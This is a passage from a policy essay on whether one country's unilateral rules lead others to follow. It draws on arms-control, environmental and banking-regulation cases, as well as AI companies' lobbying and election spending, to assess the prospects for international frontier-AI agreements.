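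Schwerhoff still thinks the experiments are somewhat relevant to climate policy, because governments appeal to fairness in negotiations and some of their voters are altruistic. Governments may also copy a rule because respectable countries have it. Fairness may therefore influence how states treat each other, but a figure such as 13 percent doesn't measure how much.

### Which countries others are likely to follow

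Schwerhoff and colleagues conclude that three characteristics of the first mover matter most.

- **Ability to generate knowledge.** A country that can develop technology and design good policies gives others something to use.
- **Credibility.** Others are more likely to believe a signal, return a favour or accept a new norm if the country is in good standing and its effort is genuine.
- **Similarity to the largest emitters.** Governments learn most about costs and policy design from economies like their own, and are readier to reciprocate with countries in a similar situation.

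These conditions can conflict. In AI, the small group of countries with frontier developers corresponds to the largest emitters. The United States and China could therefore learn a lot from each other's rules, but each has reasons to doubt the other's sincerity. The EU competes less directly with either, but it has fewer frontier developers, so they would learn less from its rules about what a country loses by restraining one.

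Schwerhoff and colleagues suggest that the encouraging reactions may well outweigh free riding and leakage, but they found no estimates of how large the encouraging effects are for climate change, and they call the overall response ambiguous. Their work shows that one country's restraint doesn't necessarily make others do less, but it doesn't establish that restraint makes them do more.

### Nixon and biological weapons

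Countries are harder to persuade by example on security than on climate policy, because a rival that doesn't follow can exploit the first mover's restraint. The most encouraging case began on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defence. Britain had already proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, and Nixon endorsed its draft. The Soviet Union wanted the same treaty to ban chemical weapons, but it dropped this demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

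The United States gave up little when it abandoned its biological weapons programme. The weapons act slowly and can spread unpredictably, and American officials doubted that they added much to a nuclear arsenal. Officials also worried that such weapons might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. The United States therefore had reason to prefer a worldwide ban to keeping its own programme.

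The treaty would probably not have come as soon without the renunciation, since the United States would have struggled to argue for a ban while it was still making the weapons. But the British proposal predates Nixon's decision, and American support for it might have persuaded the Soviet Union even if the United States had kept its stockpile for the time being. The renunciation and the American endorsement came together, so their effects are hard to separate.

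The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the convention has no formal inspection process and failed to detect the Soviet violation, which defectors eventually exposed. Washington bears some responsibility for that weakness. Wasil and colleagues note that it rejected a proposed verification method over concerns about proprietary information.

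Ken Alibek, one of the defectors and a former senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work better. So the American example was sincere but did not persuade Moscow, which had no reliable way to see that the United States had stopped and evidently did not share its view that the weapons were of little use.

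### Nuclear tests, short-range weapons and satellites

The Soviet Union got a worse response when it acted first. In August 1985, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. It extended the moratorium several times, but the United States carried out more than twenty tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

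The Reagan administration said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and that it could not adequately verify a ban. It also pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests, so a pause would set Moscow back less than Washington. The suspicion was reasonable, but also convenient for a government that wanted to keep testing.

Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing had some value. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let an American environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which suggested that Moscow might accept monitoring on its own territory. By the end of 1992, Russia, France and the United States had all suspended testing, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, though it has never entered into force. The moratorium may have helped make these steps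 possible, but the end of the Cold War explains their timing much better.

A narrower offer had worked in 1963. President John F. Kennedy announced in June that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained, and in August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy's commitment was conditional, and it required little sacrifice because all three countries could go on testing underground. His promise was not the only reason for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides the previous autumn, and Kennedy announced new talks in the same speech.

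The quickest response came in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps, and Gorbachev announced them eight days later.

Both governments had reason to hurry because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and neither side wanted thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across the republics. Gorbachev might have pulled many of them back anyway, but Bush's announcement made it easier to do so without appearing weak. A negotiated treaty would probably have come too late, since the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December. Moving this quickly meant that neither side could inspect what the other had done,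 and American officials have since accused Russia of failing to carry out all of its promises.

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for such commitments. By the end of 2023, 36 other countries had joined the United States in making the pledge, including every member of the EU.

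Most of the 37 countries had no means of carrying out the tests they renounced. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and the last three were not among the 37. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. No treaty bans the tests. The pledge may make a future test more embarrassing for the country that carries it out, but it hasn't persuaded the countries whose restraint would matter most.

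### What separates the moves that others followed

Signalling theory and the experiments both suggest that a first mover has to make a real sacrifice to persuade others. In these security cases, though, the moves that rivals matched had required little sacrifice from the first mover. Brandt's point about similar sacrifices may explain this. If a weapon is of little use to one great power, it may well be of little use to its rival, which can then give it up easily too. When a rival has more to lose, as the United States believed it had in 1985, it can refuse to follow even if the first mover makes a real sacrifice.

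Visibility affects whether a country that follows another's restraint keeps its word. A country can't secretly test a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere or fill an orbit with debris, but the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. Visibility did not decide whether countries followed in the first place. The United States ignored the Soviet test moratorium even though it was fairly easy to check from a distance, at least for large explosions, while the Soviet Union matched the withdrawals of 1991 within days even though they were hard to see.

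The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention after the United States had renounced biological weapons, but it was building more of the weapons it had promised to give up. The treaty had no inspections, which may have made it easier for Moscow to sign. Counting signatures would therefore overstate how well the American example worked. Wasil and colleagues expect that any international agreement on AI will need effective verification, given how much strategic value AI may have.

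Limits on frontier AI would be a difficult case on all these grounds. The first country to adopt them could give up a great deal, its rival might value the technology just as highly, and outsiders would find a halt in research harder to confirm than a halt in nuclear testing. None of the security cases shows a rival giving up a weapon it still wanted because another country had done so first.

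## Why do regulated companies ask for their foreign rivals to be bound too?

Most companies would rather have no rule, but once their own country imposes one unilaterally, they have a reason to want their foreign competitors to obey it too. They may then lobby for an international agreement, even if the rule has persuaded nobody abroad.

### From fighting a rule to exporting it

A made-up example shows the incentive. Two domestic companies and one foreign company sell the same product in one market. The price is 10 minus their total output, production costs nothing, and each company chooses the output that maximizes its profit, so each earns 6.25. A national rule then adds 1 to the cost of every unit the domestic companies make. Their profits fall to 4 each, while the foreign company's profit rises to 9. If the foreign company had to follow the same rule, each of the three would earn about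 5.06.

The domestic companies would most like the rule repealed, which would give each of them back 2.25, compared with only 1.06 if it were extended abroad. If both campaigns cost the same, lobbying for extension makes sense only when it is more than twice as likely to succeed as lobbying for repeal. That can happen once a rule is popular or well established. The rule's original campaigners then become useful allies, because they want it to apply in more places.

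DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, found this alliance behind US conservation policy. The title refers to an old joke about bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the bans closed their legal competitors. DeSombre studied 13 American laws that used import restrictions to push other countries into conservation measures. Industry and environmentalists may have fought over the original standard, but once it was in place they worked together to extend it abroad. The companies wanted foreign competitors to meet the same standard or lose access to the American market.

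Shrimp fishing followed this sequence closely. In 1987 the US government required many shrimpers to fit their nets with turtle excluder devices, trapdoors that let sea turtles escape. Shrimpers complained that the devices let shrimp escape too, and in July 1989 some blockaded ports on the Gulf of Mexico. That November, Congress banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment that may harm sea turtles. NOAA Fisheries' *Shrimp Import Legislation for Sea Turtle Conservation* explains that the ban exempts countries with comparable protection programmes and those whose fishing does not threaten turtles.

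The government at first applied the ban only to the Caribbean and the western Atlantic. Environmental groups sued, and in December 1995 a court extended it to all shrimp-catching countries, about 70, according to DeSombre's *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy*. A year later, countries in the Americas concluded a convention on sea turtles that requires shrimp trawlers to use the devices. They had some reason to cooperate anyway, since turtles migrate between their waters. But the convention closely copies the American requirement, and shrimp exporters had a lot to lose, so without the US law the convention would probably have come later or left the devices out.

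### Which rules travel

DeSombre reports that almost all the American environmental sanctions in the 1995 study benefited both the environment and some part of industry. That makes an interest shared by environmentalists and industry the best available predictor of an attempt to extend a rule abroad. However, all 13 laws in the study already carried import restrictions, so they can't show how often a costly rule leads the two groups to form an alliance. DeSombre's later book is a better test because it examines which domestic rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries the United States tried to extend. There, too, DeSombre gives regulated industries an important role. This suggests that campaigners will struggle to get a rule extended unless it imposes costs on an industry that faces foreign competition.

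Whether the attempt succeeds depends largely on how much the other country needs the market and whether it believes the threat. DeSombre notes that the most successful sanctions are the ones a government never has to impose, and that many targets changed their behaviour after a threat alone. A smaller market can be forced to back down. In the early 1990s Austria required labels on tropical timber and raised the tariff on it by 70 percent, but it repealed the law after exporting countries complained and threatened to boycott Austrian companies. Austria also had no tropical loggers of its own, so the cost of the law fell on foreigners from the start.

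Even a law with strong support on both sides may go unenforced. Since 1972, the Marine Mammal Protection Act has required imported seafood to meet the standards that protect whales and dolphins from American fishing. The government largely ignored this requirement until 2016, according to NRDC's *U.S. Government Agrees to Halt Seafood Imports Tied to Deadly Bycatch*. When environmental groups won a settlement in January 2025, one of their lawyers said the settlement would "level the playing field" for fishermen, according to a statement from the Center for Biological Diversity.

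American seafood importers then sued to stop the resulting bans, which covered 272 fisheries in 46 countries. Southern Shrimp Alliance's *Commercial Fishing Groups and Environmentalists Oppose Attacks on MMPA's Import Provisions* describes how eight fishing organisations sided with the environmentalists, who attached a statement by the Alliance's deputy director to their court filing. The government settled with the importers anyway, and agreed to let in crab from five of the fisheries while it reconsidered those bans. Importers and restaurants profit from cheap foreign supply, so an industry may be divided over whether to restrict foreign rivals.

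An import ban may also reduce the demand for an international agreement. Shrimpers who sell mainly at home get most of what they want once foreign shrimp either meets the standard or is kept out. Companies that compete in other countries' markets need more than an American import ban, which doesn't help them there. American exporters were in this position under the ban on foreign bribery, as was DuPont, which sold ozone-depleting chemicals around the world.

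### Cheaper ways out

Companies have several alternatives to seeking a treaty, and most of them are quicker.

| Response | When it is likely to be cheaper than a treaty |
|---|---|
| Repeal | The rule is new and few voters would defend it |
| Weakening | Officials can grant exemptions or compensation to companies that face foreign competition |
| Lax enforcement | Outsiders can't easily see violations, or the regulator lacks money or will |
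| Relocation | The rule applies to production, not sales, and staff and equipment can move |
| National override | A state or province made the rule, and the national legislature would replace it with something milder |
| Import restrictions | Foreign rivals depend on the home market, and most of the competition takes place there |

A treaty becomes attractive to companies that have lost the fight against regulation at home, sell all over the world and can't easily move. Even then, they can only ask their government to negotiate one. But opposition from business doesn't always prevent a treaty. The model in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements* (2016) suggests that a powerful business lobby may make a government more willing to sign.

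### Companies that gain from a costly rule

In DeSombre's account, regulated companies lose business to foreign rivals and want to win it back. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* explains why some companies support a costly rule from the start. The rule may raise their domestic competitors' costs by more than their own, and the customers they gain can be worth more than the rule costs them.

Suppose the rule in the earlier example still adds 1 to one domestic company's unit cost but adds 3 to the other's. The first company earns 6.25, the same as with no rule, while the second earns only 0.25. If the foreign company's unit cost also rose by 1, the first company would earn 7.56. It would therefore do best under an international rule, but its high-cost competitor would still prefer repeal.

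Foreign competition makes a company less likely to support a rule that raises both its own costs and a domestic competitor's. In Kennard's model, with two domestic companies and no foreign ones, the low-cost company gains if the rule raises its competitor's costs by more than twice as much as its own. With one foreign competitor outside the rule, the domestic competitor's costs must rise by more than three times as much, and with two, by more than four times.

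Kennard tests the idea on a 2009 bill to cap US carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Fewer than one company in a hundred lobbied for the bill, but companies were more likely to do so if a larger share of their competitors were in areas that relied on coal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a rise in the probability of support from about 0.8 to 1.4 percent, a relative increase of about 70 percent. The evidence is only a correlation.

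Individual cases fit the explanation well. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, supported the bill, while its competitor Noranda, which relied on coal power, opposed it and threatened to move to Mexico. In Colorado, the electricity company Xcel fought a renewable energy standard in 2004, but joined the campaign for a stricter one in 2007 after finding that the first standard hurt its competitors' ageing gas plants much more than it hurt Xcel.

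Companies that gain in this way may not want a treaty. Kennard argues that a multinational that makes its components abroad may support a national rule because it raises costs only for competitors that make theirs at home. An agreement that imposed the same costs abroad would remove that advantage, so the company could sincerely support the national rule and quietly oppose extending it.

### What AI companies have asked for

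American AI companies have mostly lobbied over who should regulate them inside the United States. In a March 2025 submission to the White House on its planned AI strategy, OpenAI proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. It argued that burdensome state laws could benefit China. Unlike the shrimpers, who wanted their foreign competitors regulated, OpenAI cited foreign competition as a reason to regulate American companies less. In its own submission, Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier AI and for the US government to oppose restrictive rules abroad.

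In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

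In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans, but said it would prefer a federal standard. OpenAI had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. When New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, both companies expressed support and again called for federal legislation.

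AI executives have also called for international rules. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Amodei's 2026 plan for pacing frontier development also aims at worldwide coordination. These are poor examples of DeSombre's mechanism, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was trying to extend to foreign rivals a national rule it had failed to defeat. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would slow Chinese developers without holding them to any safety standard.

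### What the election money was for

Spending is better evidence of priorities than endorsements are, because it costs more. In 2026 the industry could spend heavily through super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses a different tracker and puts the total at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules or oppose the industry's influence. These figures exclude state elections, for which Meta set up its own committees.

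The largest network on the light-regulation side, Leading the Future, wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna jointly gave another $25 million. Brockman's support for an international inspectorate for superintelligence is compatible with opposing state laws in the meantime, but his money went to the campaign against state laws. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

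The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore did not elect an opponent of laws like the RAISE Act.

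Leading the Future then became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash in both parties. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Much of its spending went to safe seats, so its overall win rate means little. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern in the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

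In November, Leading the Future lost the three general-election races that Gage counts as competitive, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. Sataua also lists a Florida district as close. Leading the Future's candidate there, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat a Republican on whom Public First had spent three times as much. Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost, though its Democrats won.

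Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, so party explains these results at least as well as AI policy does. Voters were also often angry about something other than AI policy. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises opposition to data centres, and voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Someone who objects to a data centre nearby may have no opinion about testing frontier models. The elections are better evidence that the industry's spending failed to protect it from regulation than that voters want any particular safety law.

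### Removing rules at home comes first

So far, companies that dislike AI rules have mostly pushed to remove them at home, while those that support rules have spent their money on strengthening them there. Neither large network campaigned mainly for foreign developers to face the same requirements.

This is roughly what we would expect given the companies' incentives. State AI laws are new, they probably cost large developers little, and Congress could still override them. Lancieri argues that companies and governments have to trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, against the risk of fragmentation, in which they face many conflicting rules. American developers' complaints about state laws are mostly about fragmentation, which a single federal law would solve without any foreign government's help.

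AI developers' position could change. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) argues that companies may move from opposing regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking. American carmakers disliked emissions rules, but in the 1960s they accepted federal standards when the alternative was a different standard in each state. A campaign to override state AI laws could likewise end with a federal law that is costly to comply with. If developers then failed to get it repealed, DeSombre's account predicts that they would ask for Chinese competitors to face the same costs. They would not have this reason to ask if the federal law were weak.

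They would also have less leverage than the shrimpers had. Foreign shrimp has to cross the border to reach American customers, but anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. Its developer may not depend on American sales, and so might ignore a threat to close the American market.

### Do large developers want to burden small ones?

Critics suspect that large developers support regulation because it hurts smaller competitors. If testing and reporting cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but one with $10 million would spend half its revenue on them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. According to Gage, the backers of Leading the Future also believe that regulation entrenches incumbents.

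Alliances between companies and campaigners have produced bad rules before. The Cato Institute gives the example of a US law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. Miners of cleaner western coal lost their advantage, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the east celebrated, along with most environmental groups.

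The objection is weaker against the AI laws that companies have endorsed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their main duties only on the largest developers, so start-ups avoid most of the cost. Capture also doesn't explain why leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides. Kennard's theory might, if the two companies expect the same rules to cost them different amounts. The objection is stronger against a licence that every developer would need, whatever its size.

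A company with a selfish motive could still help bring about an international agreement, just as the shrimpers did not need to care about turtles. But the motive would affect the terms, because a developer that wants to handicap its competitors will ask for requirements it already meets. Foreign governments could then reasonably suspect protectionism. Free traders accused the United States of protectionism when it banned tuna caught in ways that harmed dolphins, and international trade panels twice ruled against the ban.

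## How does a national law change a government's position in negotiations?

A government negotiating abroad also needs support at home from its legislature, its officials and any interest group strong enough to obstruct a deal. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this a two-level game. Passing a law before talks begin can change which deals these domestic groups will accept and how other governments fare if they refuse to sign.

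### Bargaining abroad and at home

Putnam divides a negotiation into two stages. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then each side's constituents accept or reject it. He calls the second stage ratification, which includes any decision needed to carry out the agreement, not only a formal vote. For example, ratification fails if a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but the country's unions refuse to cooperate.

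A country's win-set is the range of agreements that its domestic politics would accept. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely, but a government with a small win-set may get better terms. House sales work the same way. Suppose a seller will take no less than $300,000 and a buyer would pay up to $400,000. If the buyer's bank refuses to lend more than $350,000, the seller has to accept that or lose the sale. If the bank's limit is $280,000, there is no sale.

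Governments deliberately cite domestic constraints as a bargaining tactic. During the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam credits the general point to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that a law can give negotiators a firm position that the other side can see. Schelling also warned that the other side might never be able to accept that position.

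The size of a win-set, the range of deals that constituents would approve, depends heavily on what happens if there is no agreement, because constituents compare a treaty with having no treaty rather than with a better treaty. People who would lose little if the talks failed have less reason to accept a deal. Putnam therefore expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to sign fewer agreements and to demand more in those they do sign.

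A government may also promise something that it can't deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the 1960s, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Other governments are wary of dealing with a country that they fear won't be able to keep its promises. An existing national law can reassure them, since a country that already enforces a standard only has to promise to keep doing so.

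### A law that opens a deal and may close it again

A hypothetical example, which is not Putnam's, shows how a law can move both win-sets. Two countries are discussing a treaty that would set a minimum strictness for AI rules, on a scale from 0 to 10. Country A could win domestic approval for a minimum of 0 to 2, because its companies oppose anything stricter. Country B could win approval for 3 to 6, because its legislature thinks a weaker treaty would only give A's companies political cover and a stricter one would cost too much. The two ranges don't overlap.

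A then passes a law at 6. Its companies now face strict rules with or without a treaty, so they want their foreign rivals bound too, as the American shrimpers did. A will accept any common minimum of 3 or more, since it can keep its own rule at 6. If B's position stays the same, the two countries can agree on anything from 3 to 6.

But B's position may change, because it already benefits from A's restraint and so has the same reason to free ride as the countries in Hoel's model. B may now accept only a treaty of 0 to 2, which would earn it some goodwill and require it to give up little.

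| | A accepts | B accepts | Possible treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's law | 0 to 2 | 3 to 6 | None |
| After A's law, if B's position stays the same | 3 or more | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| After A's law, if B relies on it | 3 or more | 0 to 2 | None |
| If A's law will certainly lapse without a treaty of at least 3 | 3 or more | Up to 6 | 3 to 6 |

In Putnam's framework, the law makes failed talks worse for A's companies and less bad for B. The example leaves out why A's politics changed. A legislature willing to pass a rule at 6, perhaps after a serious accident, might have accepted a strict treaty by then anyway. In that case the accident widened A's win-set, and the law's only effect may have been to give B a reason to wait.

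A conditional commitment can reopen the range, as the last row shows. A could write its law so that it lapses unless B agrees to a minimum of at least 3. If B believes that A would let the law lapse, it has a reason to agree, because refusing would mean losing the benefit of A's restraint.

Suppose A's restraint is worth 4 to B, signing a treaty earns B goodwill worth 2, and each point of strictness reduces the treaty's value to B by 1. If B is sure that A's law will stay even without a treaty, it will accept a strictness of at most 2. If B is sure that the law will lapse without a treaty, it will accept up to 6. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, it will accept up to 4. The weakest treaty A wants has a strictness of 3, which B will accept only if it thinks the law has at least a 25 percent chance of lapsing without a treaty.

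B will often have good reason to doubt A's threat to drop its law. If the law does more good than harm in A whatever B does, which Sunstein believes is true of most AI regulation, A would hurt itself by dropping it. The threat is more believable for expensive limits on frontier development, which A might not want to bear alone. But if A carries it out, both countries lose the protection. A could reduce this danger by keeping its rule at 3 whatever B does and raising it to 6 only if B joins, but B would then have less to lose by refusing.

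### Laws that depend on what other countries do

Legislatures have written such conditions in several forms. One is the reciprocity clause, which gives foreigners a benefit only if their own country offers something similar. Feldberg (1990) describes one in the US Primary Dealers Act, which bars foreign firms from dealing directly with the Federal Reserve in government securities if their home country denies American firms the opportunities it gives its own firms.

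A reciprocity clause also led foreign governments to quickly copy an American law on computer chips. In 1984 Congress created a new form of legal protection for chip layouts. Foreign companies could have it only if their governments protected American designs in a similar way or were making progress towards doing so. Japan passed its own law in 1985, and the European Community adopted a directive in 1986. An international agreement took longer. The United States and Japan refused to sign a 1989 treaty on chip layouts, which never took effect, though most of its rules became binding through a world trade agreement in 1994. The clause worked because foreign chipmakers wanted the protection. A safety rule is mostly a burden, so a country gains no leverage by exempting foreign companies from it. The country would have to withhold something else, such as access to its market.

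A legislature can also make a law conditional on others acting. In 2013 Connecticut passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, but it would apply only once four other states, including a neighbour, had passed similar laws and the northeastern states with such laws had a combined population of 20 million. Those conditions were never met. Vermont passed a labelling law without conditions, which took effect on 1 July 2016. Food companies had been lobbying Congress to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and by the end of that month a national labelling law had replaced Vermont's. The unconditional law achieved more, although countries have no Congress above them to impose a common rule.

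In its 2009 climate legislation, the EU set a target of cutting emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020, and offered to raise it to 30 percent if an international agreement committed other developed countries to comparable cuts. The Copenhagen conference that December produced no such agreement, and the EU never adopted the higher target for 2020. The extra ten percentage points probably mattered too little to other large emitters to change their policies.

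A lapse clause in a national law ends a restraint if other countries don't share it. In 1992 Congress banned American nuclear tests after 30 September 1996, unless another country tested after that date. India's tests in May 1998 lifted the ban, but the United States did not resume testing. It evidently had other reasons for restraint, so a government that had doubted the threat to resume testing would have been right.

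Congress sometimes also orders the executive to negotiate. The 1989 law on shrimp and sea turtles, for example, required the secretary of state to seek agreements with other countries. An order like this makes it harder for officials to neglect the subject, but it gives foreign governments no new reason to agree.

The best-known laws on frontier AI do not make their main safety duties depend on what rival countries do. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and those in California's SB 53 on 1 January 2026. Some narrower provisions in both laws are conditional. Under the AI Act, foreign testing bodies can certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. SB 53 allows developers to report incidents under a federal standard once California has judged it equivalent. China's 2023 measures on generative AI encourage but do not require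 participation in writing international rules.

A US rule on chip exports, issued in January 2025, came closer to a reciprocity clause. The Biden administration planned to let many countries buy a larger number of advanced chips if their governments signed security arrangements with Washington. Even this offer was mainly meant to keep chips secure and out of China, and it did not require other countries to restrain their own AI developers. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

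### Acting before an opponent takes office

A government may also legislate early because it expects to lose power. *Can Unilateral Leadership Promote International Environmental Cooperation?* (Urpelainen, 2011) models a "green" politician who worries about environmental damage and may soon be replaced by a "brown" one who cares about it only a little. The green politician can cut emissions now, which makes later cuts cheaper at home. The brown successor may then be willing to join an international agreement that would otherwise have seemed too expensive.

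Suppose the green politician values a future agreement at 12, the brown one values it at 6, and complying with it will cost 10. The brown politician would then refuse to join. If the green politician spends 6 now, the later cost falls to 5 and even the brown one joins. After both costs, the green politician gains 1, compared with nothing if there is no agreement. A green politician who was certain to stay in office would do better to wait, pay the full 10 and gain 2. With these invented numbers, acting early makes sense only if the chance of losing office is above 50 percent.

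Early action has to leave behind something that a later government can't easily undo. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The testing institute that Biden's administration founded survived under a new name. Its staff and methods could make a future agreement easier for the United States to carry out, although they have not made the Trump administration keen to make one. Urpelainen says only that early action can work under plausible conditions, and that it is not a panacea.

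### When early laws get in each other's way

Once companies and regulators have adapted to a national rule, they can more easily accept a treaty with a similar design, but they may resist one with a different design. Suppose two countries would each gain 3 from having the same rule, but whichever changed its rule would lose 5. One of them should switch, since the total gain of 6 exceeds the loss. But the country that switches ends up 2 worse off unless the other compensates it, so each waits for the other. A similar problem held up the ozone negotiations, in which the United States and the European Community each favoured the kind of control it already had.

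Putnam uses a voting example to show why a divided country may find it easier to make a deal. Voters might face two possible AI treaties, one based on licences and one on testing. In a divided country, 45 percent would accept only licences, 45 percent would accept only testing, and 10 percent prefer testing but would accept either. Both treaties would pass with 55 percent. In a more united country, 90 percent would accept only licences, so a testing treaty would fail. If an early licensing law united the divided country in this way, its negotiators would have one possible deal instead of two.

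### Bank capital and the Basel Accord

Banking regulation is a useful case because it went from a national law to an order to negotiate, then a two-country deal, then a wider agreement, all within five years. Bank capital is, roughly, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. With $8 of capital, a bank can lend $100 if capital must be at least 8 percent of loans, but $200 if the minimum is 4 percent. Banks under a strict national rule therefore complain that foreign banks can lend more cheaply.

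In *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, Oatley writes that by the early 1980s, the nine largest American commercial banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140 percent of the banks' capital. When these countries could not repay, Washington turned to the IMF to help them. Congress agreed to contribute $8.4 billion, but demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks objected that they already faced tough competition from Japanese banks. Oatley says Congress responded by linking higher requirements to the completion of an international agreement.

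The law Congress passed in 1983 was less conditional than this suggests. As it stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, it requires regulators to set minimum capital levels and does not make them wait for other countries. It also requires the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks. Another section of the U.S. Code requires regulators to consult foreign supervisors and seek "effective and consistent" policies on international lending. Regulators announced a minimum for the whole American industry in 1985, more than two years before any international agreement. The link to foreign rules was therefore political, and the United States did act first.

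The law also made American promises easier to keep. In 1981 a federal court had ruled that one of the main bank regulators could not require a minimum ratio of capital to assets. Federal Reserve History's *Bank Capital Standards* (2024) explains that the 1983 law was the first to give federal regulators clear authority to set and enforce minimums. Without it, American officials might have agreed to a standard abroad and then lost in court when they tried to impose it, an example of what Putnam calls involuntary defection.

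On 8 January 1987, after three months of talks, American regulators and the Bank of England announced a common way of measuring banks' capital. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) presents it as a response to international banks' growing demands for national rules to converge. The two governments hoped that other countries would follow, according to the Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987).

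The proposal weighted each type of asset by its risk. Ordinary business loans counted in full, and short-term loans to other banks counted for a quarter. The proposal also allowed national exceptions, so the two countries did not have to decide which of them should switch every time their rules differed. For example, British regulators gave loans to local authorities a weight of 25 percent, while American regulators gave most state and local debt 50 percent.

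In December 1987 the committee of banking supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, agreed on a standard that built on the British and American proposal. The final version, published in July 1988, set a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent for internationally active banks, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted it. Each country's authorities put the accord into their own rules, so it did not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires in the United States.

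### Did everyone gain from Basel?

In *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, Kapstein (1989) describes the accord as a solution to a shared problem. New financial practices had made national rules less effective, but governments also wanted to attract business and often loosened their rules to give their banks a cost advantage. In Kapstein's account, changes in the market, a growing common understanding of the risks, and British and American leadership enabled governments to overcome these competing pressures.

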